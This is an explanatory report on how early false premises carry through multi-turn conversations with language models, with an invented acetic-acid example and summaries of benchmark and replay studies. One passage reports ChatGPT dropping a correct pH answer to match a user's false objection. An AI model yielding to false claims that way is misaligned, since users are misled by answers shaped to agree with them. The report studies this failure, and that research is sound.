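# Early errors that persist through a conversation with a language model, and why users miss them

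## What an error carried through a conversation looks like

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and a conversation with one can last many messages. Sometimes an early reply contains a mistake, either the model's own or one taken from the user, and later replies build on it as if it were correct, so the answers are consistent with one another but wrong.

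In this report, a carried error is a false premise from an earlier turn that later replies rely on without re-examining it. A turn is one message from the user or one reply from the model. A premise is a claim that later steps take as given.

### How a chat model uses the conversation so far

A model writes in tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. In symbols, token number t comes from the distribution p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Everything to the right of the bar is the context, which in a chat includes the model's own earlier replies.

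The model keeps no separate record of what it has said. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, which means the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with each new message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same arrangement. Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers so the developer doesn't have to resend it, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input to each new request.

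An earlier reply therefore reaches the model as text with a label for whose turn it was. The label doesn't show whether anyone checked the content or whether the model wrote it. Anthropic points out that developers can write earlier "assistant" messages, and with some models they can also write the beginning of the next reply. In the guide's example, the user asks for the Latin name for the ant, with three lettered options, and the developer starts the reply with "The answer is (". The model completes the developer's sentence with the letter C and stops.

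To find out how much a model's old replies influence its new ones, Huang, Choshen and colleagues at MIT and IBM (2026) replaced the old replies with unrelated filler and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answer again (*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*). In one new answer, the model apologised for the filler as if it had written it, calling its earlier replies "unrelated garbage text". This is a single anecdote from a spot check, but it fits the mechanism, in which a model treats whatever is in the assistant's place in the transcript as its own work. A later section covers why models then build on that work instead of re-examining it.

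### What counts as a carried error

Three conditions have to hold at once: the premise is false, at least one later step depends on it, and no reply flags it.

Falsity is the simplest of these. It excludes cases where a model assumes something without grounds and turns out to be right. Doing so is poor practice and may mislead the user about how much evidence the model had, but it carries no error into later turns.

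A later step depends on an earlier premise if correcting the premise would change the step. Many early mistakes do no further harm because the conversation moves on and nothing later depends on them. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify user messages in real chats and judged 36.4 per cent of them self-contained, meaning that a reader could answer them without the earlier turns. A run of wrong answers does not show that the later ones depend on the earlier ones. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions and their follow-ups, five models gave a wrong answer 35 to 44 per cent of the time when their previous answer had been wrong, against 6 to 22 per cent when it had been right. For GPT-5, the rates were 38.6 and 6.3 per cent. This gap could come from carried errors or from hard cases, in which every question is difficult and the model gets each one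 wrong independently, and comparing the rates cannot distinguish the two.

Flagging means telling the user that a claim is uncertain, assumed or now known to be wrong. For example, "If the acid ionises completely, the pH is 1.0" flags an assumption, which the user can then check. A late flag also counts. If a model writes in its fourth reply that a figure in its first was wrong, it has stopped carrying the error, even if the user has already used the figure.

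### Where the false premise comes from

The model may make the mistake itself, by getting a fact wrong or misreading the user. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) gives an example of misreading. An assistant helping to book a flight asks what departure time works, and the user replies, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant records the opposite constraint, a departure before 6 p.m. From then on it rules out the flight the user wants, and more detail about price or airline can't correct this. When the user finally rejects a proposal, the rejection shows that the proposal was wrong, but not which earlier interpretation was at fault.

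A second source of early errors is a gap in what the user has said. People seldom give every relevant detail in their first message, and a model that answers anyway has to fill in the rest. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by revealing complete problems piece by piece. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The melting is revealed last, so a model that answers before then will assume that no snowballs melt and give three hours. The correct answer is five, because the boy gains only 12 an hour. The researchers found that models in their simulated conversations often made such assumptions, offered a full solution too early, and then kept relying on it after the missing facts had arrived.

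Uçar, Lopez-Gazpio and Lopez-Gazpio (2025), in *Evaluating and challenging the reasoning capabilities of generative artificial intelligence*, asked ChatGPT how much sodium hydroxide to add to water to reach pH 11.5, without giving the concentration of the sodium hydroxide solution. The model assumed 1 M (one mole per litre) and gave a definite amount. For a litre of water, that amount is roughly 3 millilitres, but someone using a 0.1 M solution would need about 32.

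The user can also supply the false premise. Uçar and colleagues asked for the pH of HCl₃, a compound that does not exist. The model at first suggested there might be a misunderstanding, but it did the calculation when the user insisted that the formula was right. The model in these chats was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, so they illustrate the forms the failure takes but provide little evidence of how often current models fall into it.

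### A worked example: acetic acid

The following conversation is an invented example, not a model's output, written so that readers can follow every number. All the calculations ignore the small change in volume from mixing one solution with another.

A user has a 0.10 M solution of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, and asks for its pH. The pH is the negative base-10 logarithm of the concentration of hydrogen ions in moles per litre, so a fall of one unit means ten times as many hydrogen ions. The model treats acetic acid as a strong acid, one whose molecules all release their hydrogen ion. That puts the hydrogen ion concentration at 0.10 M, and the reply gives

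pH = −log(0.10) = 1.0.

This is the right answer for hydrochloric acid. Acetic acid is weak: most of its molecules stay whole. Its acid constant Ka, the product of the hydrogen ion and acetate concentrations divided by the concentration of intact acid, is 1.8×10⁻⁵ in OpenStax's *14.7 Acid-Base Titrations*, a chapter of a free chemistry textbook. If x is the concentration of hydrogen ions, then

x² / 0.10 ≈ 1.8×10⁻⁵, so x ≈ 1.3×10⁻³ and pH ≈ 2.87.

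Only about one molecule in 75 has ionised, and the model's figure for hydrogen ions is some 75 times too high.

The user next asks how much sodium hydroxide will bring the solution to pH 4.74. Each hydroxide ion removes one hydrogen ion. On the strong-acid premise the solution starts with 100 millimoles (mmol) of free hydrogen ions per litre and should end with 10⁻⁴·⁷⁴ M, or 0.018 mmol per litre:

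100 − 0.018 = 99.98 mmol per litre.

The model replies "about 100 mmol per litre". The correct amount is half that. For a weak acid, the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation gives

pH = pKa + log([acetate] / [acetic acid]),

where pKa = −log(1.8×10⁻⁵) = 4.74. A pH equal to the pKa requires equal amounts of the two, so the user should neutralise half the acid, with 50 mmol per litre.

A user who adds 99.98 mmol has turned almost all the acid into acetate, which is a weak base. Acetate takes hydrogen ions from water and leaves hydroxide behind, with a constant Kb = 10⁻¹⁴ / Ka = 5.6×10⁻¹⁰. With y for the hydroxide concentration and 1.8×10⁻⁵ M of acid left over,

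y(1.8×10⁻⁵ + y) / 0.10 = 5.6×10⁻¹⁰, so y ≈ 2.7×10⁻⁶ and pH ≈ 8.4.

The solution is now alkaline. A user who takes "about 100" as exactly 100 gets 8.9. (The textbook's own figure for complete neutralisation is 8.72, because its example counts the added volume, which halves the concentration.)

Finally the user asks whether the pH will hold if a little acid gets in. The model answers yes, because an acetic acid and acetate solution at pH 4.74 is a buffer. As general chemistry this is correct. A buffer contains a weak acid and its partner base in comparable amounts, so that added acid or alkali gets absorbed, and OpenStax uses an acetate buffer at just this pH as its worked case. The beaker holds something else. Suppose 5 mmol per litre of strong acid gets in. It converts 5 mmol of acetate back to acetic acid:

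in the user's solution, pH = 4.74 + log(95 / 5) ≈ 6.0;
in the correct buffer, pH = 4.74 + log(45 / 55) ≈ 4.66 (with the pKa unrounded, at 4.745).

The correct buffer's pH changes by less than 0.1, while the pH of the user's solution drops by about 2.4, which means its hydrogen ion concentration rises roughly 250-fold.

The arithmetic in this conversation is correct. The logarithm of 0.10 is −1, the subtraction is right, and an acetate solution at pH 4.74 does resist added acid. Each step follows from a claim already in the conversation. But the first reply assumes, without saying so, that acetic acid ionises completely, and a user who checks only the steps will miss that error.

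The last step rests on a different claim from the step before it. A strong acid does not make a buffer, so if the model had kept treating the acid as strong, it would have answered no, because adding 5 mmol of acid per litre to 0.018 mmol of free hydrogen ions would lower the pH from 4.74 to 2.3. The "yes" depends on the second reply's claim that this is an acetate solution at pH 4.74. The error began as a wrong fact about an acid and became a wrong description of what is in the beaker, and the first and third replies now contradict each other. A chemist might notice the contradiction, and a pH meter would reveal the error immediately, but the three replies look competent to someone who has to ask whether the pH will hold.

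### Failures that resemble it

Forgetting has a different cause. Each model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one request, which OpenAI gives as 128,000 for its older GPT-4o. In a very long conversation, some of the text may no longer reach the model, which then answers without it. The acetic acid conversation would fit into that window hundreds of times, and its false premise does damage because the model still receives it. In the flight example, the words "Not before 6 p.m." also remain in the transcript, but the assistant acts on its misreading of them.

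A fresh error first appears in the last turn and isn't caused by earlier ones. If the model had given 2.87 and 50 mmol correctly and then miscalculated the logarithm of 45/55, only that last number would be wrong. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this a local reasoning failure and try to measure how common it is. They collected conversations that ended in a wrong answer, kept only problems that the model got right more than 70 per cent of the time when it received all the information at once, and had GPT-4o assign a cause to each failure. GPT-4o attributed about 70 to 90 per cent of the failures to earlier replies. That share includes more than carried errors, because it also counts what Chen and colleagues call misleading context, where the earlier replies looked correct but led the model in the wrong direction. The share also relies on GPT-4o's reading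 of the transcripts, since nobody altered the earlier replies for this count to see whether the final answer changed.

Huang and colleagues use the broader term "context pollution" for errors or habits of style that spread from earlier replies into later ones. In one of their cases, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions, and some turns later asked for a rival method, t-SNE, instead. The model copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. With the earlier reply removed from the context, it wrote the code correctly. The setting had suited the old request, so it was stale, unlike a premise that was false from the start. The category in their scheme closest to a carried error is a false fact from one reply that a later reply repeats or treats as true. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as an automatic judge, marked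 104 of 729 GPT-5.2 replies to real users' messages for pollution of any kind, and found 27 instances of this category among them.

A model can also abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, the reverse of what happens in the constructed conversation. Uçar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the pH of 0.05 M acetic acid and got a reasonable value (the method above gives about 3.0). They then objected, falsely, that acetic acid cannot have an acidic pH, and the model recalculated to fit the objection. If the user's next question uses the revised pH and the model works from it without comment, the error introduced by the user's false statement carries into later answers.

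## Measuring how much models lose over several turns

The acetic acid conversation shows how a carried error causes harm, but it is a single invented example, so we can't use it to estimate how often models go wrong. Researchers usually measure this by giving a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once in pieces over several turns, and comparing the scores. Laban and colleagues built a test of this kind that other groups have since reused.

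### The sharded conversation test

The test starts from a task with a known answer, such as the snowball problem. Laban and colleagues cut that problem into five pieces, which they call shards:

1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Every 15 minutes, 2 of them melt.

Each model then gets the problem in three forms. The full form gives the original wording in one message. The concatenated form gives the five pieces as a bulleted list, also in one message. The sharded form gives the pieces over several turns. The concatenated form is a control. If a model solved the original but failed on the list, the failure would be due to the rewording rather than the conversation.

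In the sharded form, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It is given all the pieces and opens with the question. At each later turn it reveals at most one more piece, choosing one that fits the conversation and rewording it lightly. Nobody tells the tested model that more information is coming. The tested model can ask a question, discuss the problem or answer, and the software extracts and scores each complete answer. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the pieces run out.

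In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues explain that they score each conversation by its best answer. This favours the sharded form, because a model given a task in five pieces gets up to five tries, against one when it gets everything at once. A model also loses no points for answering "three hours" before the user mentions the melting, as long as it later answers "five hours".

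The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to software tools, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents. Running each of the 600 tasks ten times in each form produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The researchers read a sample and found that mistakes by the simulator had hurt the tested model in fewer than 2 per cent of those conversations.

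### The size of the drop

In their introduction, Laban and colleagues report that the average score fell from about 90 per cent with the complete instruction to 65 per cent over several turns. Their abstract gives an average drop of 39 per cent. That figure is a different quantity and can't be calculated from those two scores, which differ by 25 percentage points, or 28 per cent of the starting score.

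The 39 per cent is an average of relative losses over all the tasks and models. On database queries, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0, a loss of 47 points, or 51 per cent of its score. In this kind of average, a small drop from a low score can count as a large loss. Claude 3 Haiku's score for summaries fell by 10 points, from 11.6 to 1.6, which counted as a loss of 86 per cent.

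The figures of 90 and 65 are harder to trace. On the four kinds of task with a clear right or wrong answer, the published scores average about 84 in the full form and 49 in the sharded form. Anyone who needs a figure in points should probably use these averages and quote the 39 per cent only as a relative loss.

Rewording accounts for little of the loss. In the concatenated form, models kept 95.1 per cent of their full score on average, although the smallest models lost more. The number of turns also matters less than one might expect. The researchers split the instructions for 31 of the longer tasks into different numbers of messages. Both models tested, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, became much less consistent as soon as the task took two messages instead of one.

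Translation was the one kind of task that didn't show this loss. The same two models scored about as well when they translated a German document two sentences at a time as when they got the whole text at once. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation intact, unlike the detail about melting snowballs, which changes the whole answer. So the loss seems to occur only when later steps depend on earlier ones, as they do when an error carries forward.

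### Aptitude and unreliability

An average can fall because a model can no longer solve some problems at all, or because it solves the same problems less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each problem. If S₁, …, S_N are the scores from N runs, each between 0 and 100, then

average performance = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N,
aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores,
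unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the gap between a good run and a bad one. The researchers compute both for each problem and then average each measure across problems.

They illustrate the difference with ten imaginary problems. Suppose that a model given the full instruction always solves nine and never solves the tenth, so its average and aptitude are both 90 and its unreliability is 0. Over several turns, its average falls to 60. If the model now always solves six problems and never solves the other four, its aptitude has dropped to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. But if it solves each of the original nine in only six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude stays at 90 and its unreliability rises to 90. On pass-or-fail tasks, unreliability is close to the share of problems that a model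 solves in some runs but not others.

The real results looked more like the second case. From the full to the sharded form, aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. A few of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Aptitude, full | Aptitude, sharded | Unreliability, full | Unreliability, sharded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 71 | 14 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 | 71 | 13 | 50 |
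| o3 | 79 | 68 | 21 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78 | 65 | 15 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 59 | 49 | 56 |

With complete instructions, the strong models were far more consistent than the small Llama model. Over several turns that advantage mostly disappeared.

Two of the models in the table, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. They lost about as much as the others. Laban and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the reasoning models' replies were on average 33 per cent longer, and a longer reply can contain more assumptions.

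Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, didn't fix the problem either. At temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability on full instructions fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In sharded conversations it stayed near 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Some randomness remains in practice at temperature zero, and a different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

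### Four behaviours behind the loss

Laban and colleagues then searched the transcripts for causes. They attribute the losses to models answering too early, relying on their earlier wrong attempts, neglecting the middle turns, and writing long replies.

The largest differences in score are linked to how early models answer. In the code and mathematics conversations, models averaged 30.9 when they gave their first full answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they gave it in the last fifth. The researchers attribute the lower scores to guesses in the early answers, as in the snowball problem, but the early and late answers were not all to the same problems. A problem that looks solvable before all the facts are in may draw an early answer and also be easier to get wrong.

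The evidence that models rely on their earlier attempts is indirect. Answers grew longer with each new try in three of the four tasks where the researchers measured length, which suggests that models were patching old answers instead of starting again. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations, compared with 668 when the model had the full instruction. Leftover material from an abandoned assumption would make programs longer, but so would ordinary untidiness, so length alone can't show whether a false premise survived.

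In the summary task, where each turn added new documents, models neglected those from the middle turns, which is closer to forgetting than to carrying an error forward. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20 per cent of the citations were to documents from that turn, and only 8 per cent each were to documents from the second and third turns.

To study the effect of reply length, the researchers ranked the ten runs of each problem by the average length of the model's replies, which controls for differences in difficulty between problems. On five of the six tasks, the runs with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50 per cent higher than those with the longest. But long replies may be a result of a conversation already going badly rather than the cause.

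None of these four analyses involved changing an earlier reply and observing the effect on the final answer. The first two behaviours match the description of a carried error well, but that is weaker evidence than such an intervention would provide.

### The objection that the requests are ambiguous

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, explain the same loss differently. They argue that the models can still do the tasks and fail because they misjudge what the user wants. They split the job in two:

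P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation),

where the sum runs over everything the user might mean. The first factor is the ability to carry out a known request, and the second is the ability to work out the request from the conversation. On their account the first factor barely changes over several turns and the second collapses.

They also defend the early guess. Developers train models to be helpful, and a model that keeps asking questions can seem evasive, so it makes sense to answer for a typical user and wait for corrections. But the simulated user in the sharded test doesn't correct the model. After the model says "three hours", the user just mentions that snowballs melt, and the model can take this as approval of its assumptions so far.

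To test the idea, Liu and colleagues put a second model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one clear request. It follows guidelines that another model wrote after comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions for the same tasks. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 48.5 per cent in sharded conversations and 72.6 per cent with the mediator. Its four scores on full instructions average 91.1 (the paper prints 92.7), so the mediator recovered a little over half the loss. DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode rose from 60.8 to 81.9, compared with 94.7 on full instructions.

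Liu and colleagues have good evidence that forgetting is a poor explanation for the loss. When they gave GPT-4o-mini an add-on that stores and retrieves facts from the conversation, its average rose only from 53.6 to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9. They also put the pieces in a logical order, because they understood the original test to have shuffled them, and the loss remained.

The mediator experiment doesn't distinguish between the effects of an unclear request and those of an earlier error. The assistant receives only the rewritten request, without the user's scattered fragments or its own earlier replies. Under one guideline in the paper's appendix, the mediator must also use only what the user provided and ignore the assistant's replies. If a wrong first attempt was making later answers worse, removing it would help just as much as removing the ambiguity.

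The claim that information is missing is true at the start of a sharded conversation, but by the last turn the user has normally stated every requirement. Models given the same pieces as a list did nearly as well as they did with the original prompt. At the last turn, it can still be unclear whether the earlier answer holds, but checking it against the new fact would often settle that.

The objection does limit what the scores mean. Laban and colleagues call their test a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue. They expect real conversations to go worse, because real users may never supply all the facts. But real users also say "no, that's wrong", which the simulated user doesn't do while revealing the facts, and such corrections would make real conversations go better. The test still shows that models do worse and less consistently when the facts come in pieces, even though they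 eventually receive all of them, and developers can use it to compare models on that point. It can't show how much of the loss comes from carried errors. Measuring that requires changing the earlier replies while keeping the user's messages the same, as the replay experiments in the next section do.

### Runs of errors in real patients' questions

*ThReadMed-QA* tests models on questions from real users instead of simulated ones. The questions come from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where patients ask questions of physicians whose credentials the moderators have checked. The test set has 238 threads with 948 questions. Each model answers a thread's questions in order, with its own earlier answers in the context, and GPT-4o grades every answer against the physician's as correct, partly correct or wrong.

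The rate of wrong answers straight after a wrong answer, given earlier for GPT-5, is what the researchers call the error propagation rate:

EPR = P(answer t+1 is wrong | answer t is wrong).

The table sets it beside the rate after a fully correct answer for each model.

| Model | Wrong after a wrong answer | Wrong after a correct answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.6% | 6.3% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 8.3% | 4.2 |
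| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 13.3% | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 15.6% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.9% | 22.0% | 1.9 |

GPT-5 has the highest ratio mainly because it was so rarely wrong after a correct answer. It was also wrong less often overall than any other model, so its first figure is based on few cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 27.1 to 50.0.

Hard conversations alone could produce such a gap, even if no error carried over from one answer to the next. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 conversations are on hard subjects, where each answer has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the chance is 4 per cent in the other 850. Suppose also that no answer influences any other. About 109 first answers will be wrong, 75 of them in the hard conversations, and about 39 of those 109 (36 per cent) will be followed by a second wrong answer. Among the 891 conversations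 that started with a correct answer, about 70 second answers (8 per cent) will be wrong. Both rates are close to GPT-5's figures.

*ThReadMed-QA* tested whether the models' own mistakes caused the decline by replacing their earlier answers with the physicians' and asking the follow-up questions again. If those mistakes were the main cause, scores should have risen. At the third question, GPT-5's score instead fell from 59.0 to 50.0 out of 100, and GPT-4o and Llama also did worse. Claude Haiku gained 3.6 points, and Gemini's small gain could be chance. The paper concludes that later questions are harder, and that this explains most of the decline over a conversation.

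That conclusion is about the average conversation, and errors may still carry over in a minority. Only 11.3 per cent of GPT-5's answers were wrong, so in most threads the swap removed an acceptable answer. The swap also removed a lot of material that may have been useful, since GPT-5 wrote about 386 words per answer and the physicians about 62. A sharper test would replace only the wrong answers and compare the next answer in those threads.

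### Results on models of 2026

Newer models still do much worse when a task arrives in pieces. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 24 September 2026) adapted 414 of Laban's tasks and ran them on eight models. The models averaged 91.73 per cent with the task in one message and 55.43 per cent over several turns. Some of the eight are small older models, but recent ones' scores fell too. Averaged over all the tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna went from about 93 to 63 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 from about 95 to 61.

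The losses were uneven. GPT-5.6 Luna dropped only from 96 to 93 per cent in programming, where one model didn't drop at all, but from 94 to 43 per cent in database queries. Five of the eight models, despite differing in ability, scored between 42 and 43 per cent on the sharded database tasks, which suggests that something in those tasks sets the limit. The one-message versions use the original wording, and without a concatenated control, rewording can't be ruled out as a cause of the losses. Chen and colleagues also score only the final reply, not the best one, so their 55 per cent isn't comparable with Laban's figures.

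The study mainly tested what happens when a user considers a change. In one example, a customer buying 4 bags suggests 2 instead, then accepts or rejects the idea. The correct price is $150 if the customer accepts the change and $300 otherwise. Compared with the plain sharded conversation, accuracy fell by 5.55 points when the user accepted a change and by 8.06 points when the user rejected it. Two clarifying messages that changed nothing lowered accuracy by 4.43 points, so part of the drop comes from extra talk of any kind.

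Chen and colleagues then looked at answers that were right in the plain conversation and wrong after a proposed change. Of those that went wrong after a rejected proposal, 59.63 per cent contained the rejected content. Of those that went wrong after an accepted change, 30.97 per cent contained the old requirement. Each of these wrong answers can be matched to a specific statement that no longer held, so this count is closer to a measure of carried errors than an overall score is, though the match doesn't prove that the statement caused the error. The confusion can also arise within a single turn, since putting the task, the proposal and the rejection into one message lowered the score by 7.52 points.

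*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 model configurations on 209 Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and, dozens of turns later, asks which flowers to buy. A good answer has to leave out lilies because they poison cats. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every requirement in only 41.1 per cent of its responses. The researchers picked the dialogues from 1,340 candidates partly for their difficulty, so the result doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. The dialogues are also fixed in advance, so the test can catch a model overlooking the cat or using an outdated price, but not building on its own earlier mistakes.

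### Choosing a measure

None of these studies counts the false premises that a model relies on without flagging them. The sharded test's design comes close to allowing such a count, but its software extracts the answer from the reply before scoring it, which discards any assumption the model stated. "Three hours, assuming none melt" and "three hours" get the same score, though only the first flags the assumption.

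The sharded score is still the best developed measure for comparing two models or two versions of one product. It should be reported alongside the concatenated control, in points as well as percentages, and with several runs of each problem, since one run can't reveal unreliability. A team that worries about users changing their minds will learn more from the accepted and rejected proposals of Chen and colleagues. The error propagation rate is useful for finding conversations to read, but using it to measure propagation requires comparing conversations of equal difficulty.

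Counting carried errors directly takes more work, because an evaluator has to check in every conversation whether an early claim was false, whether later answers depended on it, and whether the model flagged it. Sharded problems make the false premise easy to identify, since the evaluator knows which fact is still to come and can often predict the wrong answer that leaving it out will produce. In the snowball problem, the evaluator would count how many conversations still end with an answer of three hours after the melting has come up, and in how many of those the model ever mentioned that it was assuming no snowballs would melt.

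## Tracing a wrong final answer to the turn where it began

Suppose a snowball conversation ends with the answer "three hours", even though the user has mentioned the melting. The early reply that first gave three hours is the most obvious cause, but the model may instead have overlooked the melting in the last message, or it may be unable to solve the problem at all. An investigator can distinguish these possibilities by changing the model's earlier replies, keeping the user's messages, and checking whether the final answer changes.

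### The replay procedure

The investigation has three steps.

1. Ask the complete question afresh. Put all the user's facts into one message, in a new conversation, and ask several times. If the model still says three hours, the failure needs no explanation from the earlier replies.
2. Replay the conversation with every earlier reply neutralised. The user's messages stay the same word for word, and filler such as "Acknowledged" takes the place of each earlier reply. The model then answers the last message again. If it now says five hours, something in its earlier replies was probably keeping it from the right answer. If it doesn't, the difficulty may come from receiving the facts in pieces.
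3. Neutralise one reply at a time. Everything before that reply stays as it was, and the model writes all the later replies anew, in answer to the same user messages.

In step 3, the model has to rewrite the later replies because they may repeat the error. If the first two replies both say "three hours", replacing only the first with filler would leave a copy in the context.

A model can also fail once and succeed the next time with nothing changed, so each edit needs a comparison with reruns of the unedited conversation. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, make this comparison part of their score for repairs to failed agents. (An agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools.) They return the agent to the point just before a chosen step, let it continue five times from the repaired step and five times from its original step, and subtract:

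effect of the repair = success rate with the repair − success rate with the original step.

Reruns also need to be checked against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved an agent's surroundings at 24 points and restarted five copies from each. The copies agreed with one another at every point, but they differed from the original run at 9 points in one setting and 20 in another, because the saved files left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Anyone who compared only the copies would have thought the replay was exact. Exact repetition may be impossible with a model on a company's servers, in which case the investigator has to run both versions many times and compare their success rates.

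### Neutralising every earlier reply

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, carried out all three steps on the sharded test. They gave 627 tasks to five models at temperature zero and scored only the final reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was lower on the sharded form than on the complete form by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored highest on complete tasks, but Luna's score fell less. Every model's score fell a lot on software commands and database queries, while the drops in programming and mathematics varied more between models. Scores fell least on summaries.

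The researchers then replayed 2,973 of the sharded conversations, replacing every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041). The five models had lost 0.186 on average, so replacing their replies recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

That small average combines large effects in opposite directions. On the four kinds of task with a right or wrong answer, neutralisation corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers (51 per cent) but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong (15 per cent), a net gain of 108 correct answers out of 1,924. Earlier replies evidently contain both work the model needs and mistakes that mislead it.

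Whether neutralisation helps depends on the task. It raised scores for software commands by 0.223 but lowered scores for programming by 0.133. In programming, an earlier draft may give the model sound code to build on, though Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation. The gain of 0.036 on database queries could be due to chance. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models' scores rose. A developer who deleted old replies based on the overall average would therefore make DeepSeek perform worse.

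Filler is much shorter than the replies it replaces, and a shorter context might help a model. To check this, Li and colleagues chose ten conversations for each pairing of model and task and also tested a longer filler, which repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the original reply. In the 264 conversations with usable results, the short filler raised scores by 0.069 and the long filler by 0.068, so length can't explain the gain. Both gains are larger than 0.027 because this is a different set of conversations, so only the comparison within the set is informative. The fillers were matched to the replies in words, not tokens, and a long string of "Acknowledged" is unusual input for a model, but neither problem would easily produce such similar results.

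Li and colleagues report no reruns of the unedited conversations. This matters little for the average gain of 0.027, because a plain rerun is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but it matters more for the 303 rescues. Conversations picked because they failed will do better on almost any second attempt, and Laban and colleagues found that sharded conversations aren't fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen and colleagues found that giving their models the facts in pieces lowered accuracy by over 20 per cent on average with one attempt per problem, but by under 7 per cent when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. Some of the 303 conversations would therefore probably have come out right on a rerun without any edit.

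### Editing one reply at a time

For step 3, Li and colleagues looked for conversations in which the model had solved the complete task but failed the sharded one. Captions and summaries get graded scores, so for these they required a drop of at least 0.10. They selected 237 conversations, at most eight per pairing of model and task, before seeing any results. They then neutralised each earlier reply separately, which gave 1,440 usable edits, about six per conversation.

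At least one edit raised the final score in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7 per cent). Of the 157 conversations with a right or wrong answer, 76 (48.4 per cent) went from failure to success after a single edit. On average, 31.5 per cent of the edits in a conversation raised the final score, 57.6 per cent left it unchanged and 10.8 per cent lowered it.

The 48.4 per cent is the more informative of the two headline figures. Subtracting those 76 conversations from the 151 leaves 75 of the 80 captions and summaries, or 94 per cent, with a helpful edit. Any rise in a caption's or summary's score counted as help, and a summary rewritten half a dozen times will often score slightly higher at least once. Ignoring changes of 0.01 or less only reduces the 151 to 148. The 10.8 per cent of harmful edits also comes entirely from captions and summaries, since a pass-or-fail answer that is already wrong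 can't get worse. The 195 spoiled successes are better evidence that earlier replies can be useful.

Even the 48.4 per cent needs a baseline. Suppose that any rerun of a failed conversation had a 10 per cent chance of success, whichever reply the researchers edited. Six independent tries would then produce at least one success in 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent, of conversations. The true chance might be much lower than 10 per cent, but nobody can tell without unedited reruns. Li and colleagues did rerun the edit with the largest effect twice in each of 60 conversations. In 43 of them, the edit had the same kind of effect (help, harm or none) in all three runs.

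A reply's position in the conversation was a poor guide to how much editing it would help. Edits to earlier replies helped slightly more, but the correlation between position and effect was only −0.139, where zero means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation between effect and the number of turns left was −0.005. In 100 of the 151 conversations with a helpful edit, there was more than one position where an edit worked. An error carried from reply to reply could explain this, since editing any of several replies might stop it from reaching the final answer. The conversation could also have failed so narrowly that any change might have let it succeed. To find where an error began, an investigator therefore has to look for the earliest reply whose removal reliably helps, and then check that it contains a false claim.

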